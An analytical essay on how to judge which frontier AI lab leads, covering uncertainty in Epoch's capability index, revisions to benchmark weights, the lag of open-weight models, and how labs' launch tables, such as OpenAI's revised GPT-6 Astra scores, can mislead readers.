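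Epoch's own averages have the same mismatch. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 8 points and four months behind since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Dividing the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain estimates how long the trailing lab would need to reach today's best score at the frontier's pace, while looking back measures how long another lab took to match an existing level of capability. A lab that mixes the two will think a rival has gained or lost ground when only the method has changed.

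### How certain a lead is

In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI, 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro was next with 161.7. The lead is 0.8 points, or about three weeks. The 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is −3.7 to +5.1 points. Anything from a three-month lead for OpenAI's model to a four-month lead for Anthropic's is therefore plausible.

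Treating the errors as independent probably overstates the uncertainty. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet define the scale, so their scores have no uncertainty, and intervals tend to be wider for models further from them. GPT-5.1, just below GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. Some of that extra width comes from uncertainty about the scale above 150, and an error there would move both leading models up or down together. Anyone who can run the fit can get a better estimate by subtracting one model's capability from the other's in every simulated draw.

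Even so, Fable 5's first place is fragile. An earlier Epoch fit, covering models released up to June 2026, put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. The order reversed after Epoch refitted the index with newer data.

A larger gap is better evidence of which model is ahead. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed Fable 5 by 5.2 points in the September data. The same calculation gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points, or one to eight months. Fable 5 was almost certainly more capable on this measure, but the interval is too wide to be much help to a plan that depends on whether Moonshot is two months behind or six.

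Most changes at the top have been closer to the first case. Epoch lists 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they came out, which makes 12 changes of leader. The new leader's interval was entirely above the old one's in only one of these, when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, but when the errors are combined as above, o1's lead over o1-mini is still the only one whose interval excludes zero. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 Pro just includes it.

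### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 held the top of the ECI for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders up to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61.

In seven weeks the frontier rises by about 1.9 points, and the uncertainty around a recent leader's score is about 3 points either way. So a new leader often arrives before anyone can be confident that the old one was ahead. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also ranks the models by its current estimates, which may differ from what people believed when the models came out.

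A lab's lead can last much longer than a model's, because labs often overtake their own models. In Epoch's September data, OpenAI models held first place from April 16 to November 18, 2025, through four releases. Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, and OpenAI held first place again for the next six months. For a lab watching its rivals, these stretches matter more than the seven-week median.

### Three versions of an index in one week

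The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works differently from the ECI. It is a weighted average of scores, so one model's lead over another is the weighted average of its leads on the separate tests:

lead = Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of test i, and Fᵢ and Aᵢ are the two models' scores. Whoever sets the weights can change the result without any change in the models.

This happened in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index within a week. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on version 4.1.1, the version in use when Astra came out. Four days later, version 4.2 added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA, and the two models tied at 53.

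Both scores fell because the tests got harder, and the gap closed because Astra was better at the kind of work the new tests contain. Astra did better on software tasks in a terminal and on automating office workflows, while Fable 5.1 did better on knowledge work and scientific computing. If the tests added in version 4.3 took a fifth of the total weight and the others kept their relative weights, Fable's two-point lead on the old tests would contribute 1.6 points to the new total. Astra would need to lead by 8 points on the added tests to cancel that, which is quite believable for its strongest kind of task.

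Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, which dropped a saturated test and raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45%. The later versions are probably a better guide for someone buying agents to do office work. But no set of weights could show which model is better overall, because each was better at something. If one model had led on every test, it would have ranked first under any weights, so it is worth checking for such a lead before looking at any total. When the tests disagree, a lab learns more by weighting them according to their relevance to its own decision.

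The totals also leave out price. Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53 points, but Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 a task and Astra $3.26, mainly because Astra produced fewer tokens. A customer with a large volume of work might reasonably choose between them on price.

Frequent revisions also make it hard to follow a rival over time. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who keeps an online gallery of model designs, stores each version's scores separately and warns that comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. On November 2, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total score on version 5.0. The weights in the current version, 5.0.1, are no more neutral than the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the total to two terminal-based tests, one on software and one on science.

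The ECI handles a changing set of benchmarks better. It doesn't penalize a model for being tested on harder benchmarks, and removing one that every leading model has saturated barely changes those models' estimates. But the choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the fit without adding any new questions.

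### How far behind the open-weight models are

People most often measure the lag between closed models and the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese. In December 2026, Raschka estimated it at about three months. Raschka uses the first version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index throughout, so that revisions don't affect the comparison. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights came out to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

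HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on December 3 the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, its lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring it at release always favors the trailing lab. Other open-weight models had lags at release ranging from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

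Estimates for cybersecurity are mostly longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3's score on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a somewhat shorter lag using earlier models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Since AISI and Epoch used different tests and different models, their results aren't evidence that the gap has widened again. Open-weight models also had a longer lag, about seven months, on Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos.

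The choice of index matters even for general capability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag of open-weight models by matching them to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table compares two of these lags, and Raschka's lag for Kimi K3, with the look-back lags for the same models from Epoch's September data.

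| Open-weight model | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |

Even at the top of DeepSeek's ECI interval, the lag would be about five months, so uncertainty in its score doesn't explain the difference in the first row. That difference must come largely from which tests each index contains and how it combines them. On all three of these models, the ECI is less favourable to the open-weight side.

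Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Leaked questions or training on the skills that well-known benchmarks test could explain the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3's benchmark results probably overstated its practical performance, so he put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. His estimate rests on early use of one model, but like the private benchmark results, it suggests that public scores understate the lag.

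Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, instead estimated the gap from METR's time horizons. Its fit put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, with the horizons of open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. If those rates held, the gap would close within a year. That forecast is too uncertain for a lab to plan on, because small errors in either rate would change the date a lot, and the leading models' horizons are already close to the length at which METR considers its older test unreliable.

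All of these estimates describe the best open-weight model, which few people can run on their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. In Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. For a company that wants to run a model in its own office, the lag is much longer than three or four months.

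### Does the scale measure anything?

A more basic objection to all these numbers is that capability has no natural unit. The ECI treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88% because it assumes an S-curve, and nobody has shown that the two gains are equal in any other sense. If every capability C is replaced with g(C), where g is any increasing function, and each benchmark's curve is adjusted to match, every predicted score stays the same. The distances between models can change, but their order doesn't. The ECI's spacing is fixed only by the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, shifted and stretched, and real benchmarks fit that shape only approximately.

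Measuring in hours of human work seems more natural, but it makes progress that looks steady on the ECI look exponential. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons track the ECI closely if the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is the ECI score in their original units. The frontier was rising by 0.55 of those units a year, which multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. We can't tell from the data which scale gives the true picture.

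The objection matters less for the question of who is ahead and by how long. A look-back lag uses only dates and the order of scores, so replacing C with g(C) leaves it unchanged. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain is nearly as safe when the gap is small, because over a short stretch of the scale g multiplies both by about the same factor, g′(C), which cancels. This is a good reason to report a lead in months rather than points.

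The objection applies more strongly to claims that progress is speeding up, including Epoch's finding that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 with non-reasoning ones. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which supports the finding. But many newer benchmarks test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at, so part of the acceleration in both measures could come from the tests. A month of lag also represents a larger gap when progress is faster. A three-month lag is 1.5 points at 6 points a year, and 3.5 points at 14. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models at a time when "the months are denser".

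Benchmark designers also write their tests with current models in mind. A task that every leading model passes, or that none does, is useless for ranking them, so designers look for tasks that only some of them pass, often in coding and maths, where answers are easy to check. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A rival that has focused on something else will look further behind than it is. A lab can test how much this matters by refitting the index without each benchmark in turn, then without all the coding tests or all the maths tests. This is quick, since the original fit takes a few seconds. If the leader changes, the lead depended on the choice of tests. Refitting cannot show how the models compare on work that no benchmark covers.

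Hardly any unreleased models have an ECI score, which is the index's most serious gap for a lab watching its rivals. Epoch's data include entries for Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, marked as unreleased, and for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but neither has a score. This hardly matters to customers, who can't buy unreleased models, but a lab that wants to know whether a rival's research is ahead of its own has to allow for how long each of them holds back a finished model.

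Release dates can show the wrong lab in the lead, because labs keep finished models in-house for different lengths of time. Suppose a lab releases a model one month after finishing it, and a rival releases an equally capable one three months after that. If the rival had kept its model in-house for five months, it finished a month before the lab did, even though it was three months behind by release date. Private measures such as Anthropic's AECI can cover a lab's own unreleased models, but the lab still has to guess how long its rivals have been holding theirs.

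## Reading the comparisons that labs publish

Most people compare frontier models by reading a launch table, without running the models themselves. In a launch table, a developer lists its new model's scores beside those of its older models and some of its rivals' models. The table can mislead even if every number is correct, because the developer chooses which benchmarks and models to include, and often the test conditions.

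Suppose a lab's model and a rival's are equally good overall, and the lab tests both on 20 benchmarks. Each model will probably win about ten, partly by luck and partly because each is better at some things. If the lab publishes only the benchmarks its own model won, that model will appear to win every time. Re-running the published tests would expose the wins that came from luck, but it wouldn't reveal that the lab had left out the losses.

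### Which benchmarks labs choose

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese. They chose developers that ranked well on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and had models on Stanford's list of notable models. For each release, they recorded by hand every benchmark named in the main announcement. They excluded research papers and model cards (longer technical documents released with a model) because they wanted to know what labs tell the general public. They counted different sizes of one model as a single release so that developers with many sizes would not dominate the results.

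The study found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. Another 13% appeared in two developers' announcements, and only about 7% in six or more. Of the 231, 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, followed by GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Even AIME 2025 appeared in just 46.8% of the announcements analysed. If two labs independently chose to report AIME 2025 at that rate, both would report it only about 22% of the time.

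The row labels are unreliable too. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Labs also keep citing benchmarks after errors are reported. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after that report.

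Developers had fully or partly made 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone had made ten. None of the 231 benchmarks covered bias or safety problems, such as following hidden instructions in a web page. Labs usually report on those in model cards instead.

Baack and colleagues conclude that labs use these benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", putting market position ahead of scientific comparison. Their data support the claim about comparison better than the claim about motive. Some of the models make images, video or audio, so their developers would naturally use different tests. Labs also drop benchmarks that every leading model has saturated, which looks the same in the data as dropping an unflattering one. The dataset records which benchmarks a lab highlighted for its own model but not whether it published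 rivals' scores beside them, so a lab that was alone in using a benchmark may still have reported rivals' results on it. With only one year of data, we can't tell whether the fragmentation is getting worse.

It also helps to know who paid for a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers of the o3 announcement should have been told about the funding.

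### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026. It soon withdrew the post, then republished it with different scores by about 5 p.m. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that some scores had changed again by the following evening.

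| Score | First version | Republished version | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20, then fell to 15. In a later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Fable 5.1 is back at 87.8%. That copy also lists the older Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, while OpenAI's Chinese-language version of the post lists it at 90.2%.

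Some of the changes made Astra look weaker by comparison. Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and Claude Opus 5's rose by about two points. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. It later restored the 5.5% and said in a footnote that the test's limit of 300 turns had caused the low score.

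An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. It first blamed the post's withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the scores.

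A ten-point swing is more than "a few", but the test is small. The FrontierMath scores fit a set of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1's three scores would be 36, 32 and 34 solved. If Fable can solve a dozen of those problems only about half the time, two runs with the same setup could easily differ by four problems. Noise would then explain the difference between runs, but not how OpenAI chose which one to publish. The post has no footnote on where Fable's FrontierMath score came from. Forlini reports that rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards, and a copied score changes only if the leaderboard changes or someone picks a different source.

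Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed about the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a lab can quickly re-run a test under different conditions to raise its score, which helps its marketing. They also found that Astra's system card gave almost no detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Chen's suggestion would have resolved most of this with little effort. A dated note beside each revised score would have let readers judge the FrontierMath changes for themselves.

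### Mismatched conditions in older tables

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Chan noticed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, while the rivals' scores came from tests without that step. With the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. A caption mentioned GPT-4o's method, but a reader could easily have missed that the other models had used a different one.

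Two months earlier, Anthropic's table for Claude 3 Opus used the GPT-4 scores from OpenAI's original announcement in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Still, he preferred Opus after using both models, and he thought it reasonable for Anthropic to quote its rival's own published figures. A lab can mislead readers without meaning to, especially when a rival updates a model without publishing new scores.

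The tasks can differ as well. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, just above Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later added a note saying GPT-5's score covered only 477 of the 500 tasks. The score would be about 71.5% if GPT-5 failed all of the other 23 tasks, and about 76.1% if it solved them all. It would have needed to solve roughly 15 of them to match Opus.

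Some observers suspected that OpenAI had removed tasks that GPT-5 failed. That seems unlikely, because problems with its test machines had also limited OpenAI to 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini, months before Opus 4.1 existed. The 0.4-point lead was meaningless either way, because chance alone can move a score on 500 tasks by more than that. In the launch video's chart of the same results, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height.

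After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in a press interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single model that users could download would have matched all the scores in Meta's table.

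Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a related problem on Chatbot Arena. Some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent random errors in their ratings, the highest rating would on average have been about two standard errors above the models' true level. The versions presumably did differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage would have been real. But a rival that submitted only one version would not have gained anything from selecting the highest rating.

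### How often published scores hold up

These cases came to light because they were unusual or because the tables drew a lot of attention, so they are a poor guide to how often labs' scores are wrong. Epoch AI checked more systematically by taking the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and comparing the published GPQA Diamond score with the score from its own runs. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

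| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |

Epoch's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. No difference was larger than the standard error of the corresponding Epoch score, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

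This check would have caught a lab that added ten points to its score. But a difference had to reach about four to six points to be statistically significant, and labs often advertise smaller leads. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the seven developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about one point, so the results are consistent with anything from no inflation to about three points. The true noise is probably smaller, because Epoch's standard errors seem to include variation from the choice of test questions, and Epoch and the developers used the same questions.

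GPQA is also easy to reproduce, since it is multiple-choice and needs no elaborate harness. Even so, larger gaps do occur. Anthropic reported 65% for an earlier Claude model, while Epoch got 55%. Llama 4 Maverick passed the check despite LeCun's account, because comparing one score per lab can't show whether a lab used different models for other benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, looked for a different sign of gaming. If labs train their models towards the benchmarks they publicise, or report only good results, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. They split recent benchmarks into nine that at least one of eight leading labs had publicly reported and ten that none had, then estimated each model's capability from each group separately. Putting the two estimates on the same scale requires a shared benchmark, so they repeated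 the comparison using each benchmark in turn as the shared one.

The models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. Random splits fairly often produced differences as large as the real one (p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37), so the difference is not statistically significant evidence of gaming.

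But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out an effect of two or three months, which is longer than the three-week lead that Claude Fable 5 held on the ECI in September 2026. The method would also miss gaming that helps every model equally. Predicted scores depend only on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so such gaming would make the publicised benchmarks look easier. Averaging over all the models could also hide one lab that cheated a lot. Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the work and employs two of its authors.

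On this evidence, a lab's score for its own model on a standard test is usually accurate to within a few points. Neither check shows whether labs report their rivals' scores fairly or choose fair benchmarks, and most of the older cases involved one of those two problems.

### Proposals for better records

Few published scores get a check like Epoch's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the limit on answer length or how randomly the model chose its words. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

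When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and many of these tests probably leave more room for different setups than GPQA does, which may explain why this result looks worse than Epoch's. The figures also depend on what the database's sources recorded, so a setting that a lab disclosed only in a long technical document may count as missing.

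Reuel and colleagues propose an evaluation card for every result, which traces the score to the exact test used. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to Artificial Analysis' run of a particular version, MATH-500. The card flags missing settings and poor documentation. It also shows who reported the score and whether others got a different one under another setup, but it doesn't grade the lab.

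Software fills in the cards from public records, so labs have no new forms to complete. Earlier reporting schemes often failed because they created extra work, so this should help the cards spread. But the software can't fill in a setting that the lab never published. Labs would have to release their settings along with their scores to fix the largest gap that Reuel and colleagues found.

### A checklist, applied to GPT-6 Astra

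The questions below can be asked about any launch table. The answers describe the 40 rows of scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, as they stood after the changes.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra's table |
|---|---|
| Which benchmarks did the lab choose? | Eight have "internal" in their names. A rival beats Astra in five rows, so OpenAI did not print only its wins. |
| Which rivals are missing? | Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model at the time, has a score in 17 rows. Thirteen rows have no rival at all. For three of these, OpenAI explains that the Fable models refuse most of the questions. |
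| Who ran the rival's model? | OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, with one of its own models as the grader. The benchmark's authors ran Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Most rows have no note. |
| At what settings? | Each score is the maximum at any reasoning effort. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness, with two settings changed, and doesn't state which harness produced Opus 5's 30.2%. |
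| Are the models and tasks the same? | On two benchmarks, Fable's scores come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. On BenchCAD, a design test, Claude's scores reflect three changes to the test. |
| Could the gap be chance? | Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond is 0.7 points, or one or two questions. Its lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science is 12 points. |

To judge whether Astra was better than Fable 5.1, a reader can start with the 17 rows in OpenAI's table that give scores for both models. Ten remain after excluding internal tests and rows whose footnotes reveal a difference in setup. Astra leads in eight of these, by between 1 and 12 points, with its largest leads in science, office automation and mathematics. Although OpenAI's post introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", it trails Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last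 Exam and by 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the broadest measure of capability in the table. The gap on the index closed days later, when Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

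## Why some labs leave rivals out

OpenAI has included rivals in some of its results tables and left them out of others. Its table for GPT-4o in May 2024 included Claude 3 Opus. In April 2025, the results tables in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* covered eight models, all of them OpenAI's own. The detailed tables in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) also had eight columns and no rivals. By April 2026 OpenAI was including rivals again, and the table in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* had columns for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

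OpenAI now also publishes some results in which rivals beat its models. In the GPT-5.5 table, Gemini scores 85.9% on the web-search test BrowseComp and the standard GPT-5.5 scores 84.4%, although GPT-5.5 Pro beats both. Mint, an Indian newspaper, counted 15 benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 or its Pro version came first, seven on which Claude did and two on which Gemini did. In July, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with Claude Opus 4.8 on computer use, and in September its table for GPT-6 Astra had five rows in which a rival won.

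The 2025 posts claimed first place without giving rivals' current scores. OpenAI called GPT-5 "state-of-the-art" at coding but gave no rival's coding score. For the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, the simulated customer-service test, it reported 97% and noted that no model had scored above 49% when the test came out two months earlier. Readers couldn't tell what Claude or Gemini scored by August. Such claims are harder to check than a table with mismatched settings because readers have no rival score to examine.

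Other developers compare their models mainly with open-weight ones. The Amazon team that built Rufus-Air, for example, chose models such as GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3. This makes sense because the team's own model has an open-weight base, and because the team can run such models on its own machines without worrying that a supplier will change them. But if a table includes only open-weight models, readers can't tell from it how far the developer's model is from the best closed ones.

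When leading developers leave out results, they usually omit particular measures rather than whole models. Mistral, for example, had not published a GPQA Diamond score when Epoch AI looked for one. Labs also seldom publish scores for unreleased models and usually treat measurements from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

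### The reasons, and how well they hold up

OpenAI did not say in its 2025 posts why it left rivals out. Labs have mentioned some possible reasons in statements on related subjects, and outsiders have suggested others.

A lab may be unable to test a rival's model at its best. No lab has given this as its reason for leaving a rival out, but several have described the difficulty. In the GPT-4.1 post, OpenAI warned that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, "is highly dependent on the prompts and tools used". For GPT-5, it added a short prompt telling the model to check its solutions thoroughly, and found that the same prompt didn't help its older o3. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025 and admitted that its setup might have put them at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools.

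But comparing a new model only with the lab's own older models can be unfair in the same way. The GPT-4.1 post, which leaves out rivals, gives GPQA Diamond scores of 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 46.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used a model, instead of a fixed text pattern, to find the answer in each response. That change raised GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54% and hardly affected GPT-4.1's. The table seems to use GPT-4o's lower score, in which case about 8 of the 20 points of apparent progress came from the change in method.

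In the same post, OpenAI published an imperfect number honestly. It reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified and added that the score would be 52.1% if the 23 tasks it couldn't run counted as failures. It could have put a similar note beside a rival's score, or printed the rival's own figure and said that the rival had reported it.

Another reason is that a lab's own trend can be more informative than its rank. Mowshowitz, an outsider, argued in November 2026 that for measurements from pretraining, the change from one model to the next within a family matters most at first, even if different labs' numbers can't be compared. The argument is somewhat persuasive for released models too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, reports a score of 75.0% on a test of using a desktop computer, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for humans. Those figures would help a company already paying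 for GPT-5.2 decide whether to upgrade. A company choosing between suppliers needs the rivals' scores, though, and a table can include both, as the GPT-5.5 table does with OpenAI's previous model and two rivals.

Ranking can also encourage labs to train for the test. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that labs could easily game pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, if they agreed to use it as a limit. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that he cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Kaplan was discussing a limit on development, so applying his warning to launch tables is an inference, though a reasonable one.

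Even so, leaving rivals out of the table does little to reduce the pressure, because other people will compare any score the lab publishes with its rivals' scores. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* reported that GPT-4.1 was behind Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks. R&D World found that it also seemed to trail them on science and reasoning, but noted that nobody independent had yet tested the models head to head.

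Labs have openly worried that scores reveal their strategy. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published some of the company's pretraining measurements and acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. Anthropic, which had the same concern that autumn, instead redacted much of METR's evidence.

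This is a good reason to keep some internal measurements private, but a poor one for leaving rivals out of a launch table, because rivals can run any benchmark they like on a model once it is on sale. Secrecy about internal work also makes it harder for the public to judge the evidence for itself. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

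OpenAI came closest to explaining why it left rivals out when it wrote about customers. Its April 2025 post said it had trained GPT-4.1 "with a focus on real-world utility", and *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes chief executive Sam Altman: "Benchmarks are strong, but we focused on real-world utility". Customers' tasks are probably a better guide than a public benchmark, but that is an argument against relying on benchmarks. It doesn't explain why the post reported more than a dozen of them without rivals' scores.

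Customers can also compare rivals on their own tasks. The GPT-4.1 post describes a test by Qodo, which makes code-review software, comparing the model with other leading models on 200 proposed software changes. GPT-4.1 gave the better suggestion in 55% of cases. If each change was a single independent comparison, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the models being equally good. The post doesn't name the other models. The other customers it quotes mostly compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o.

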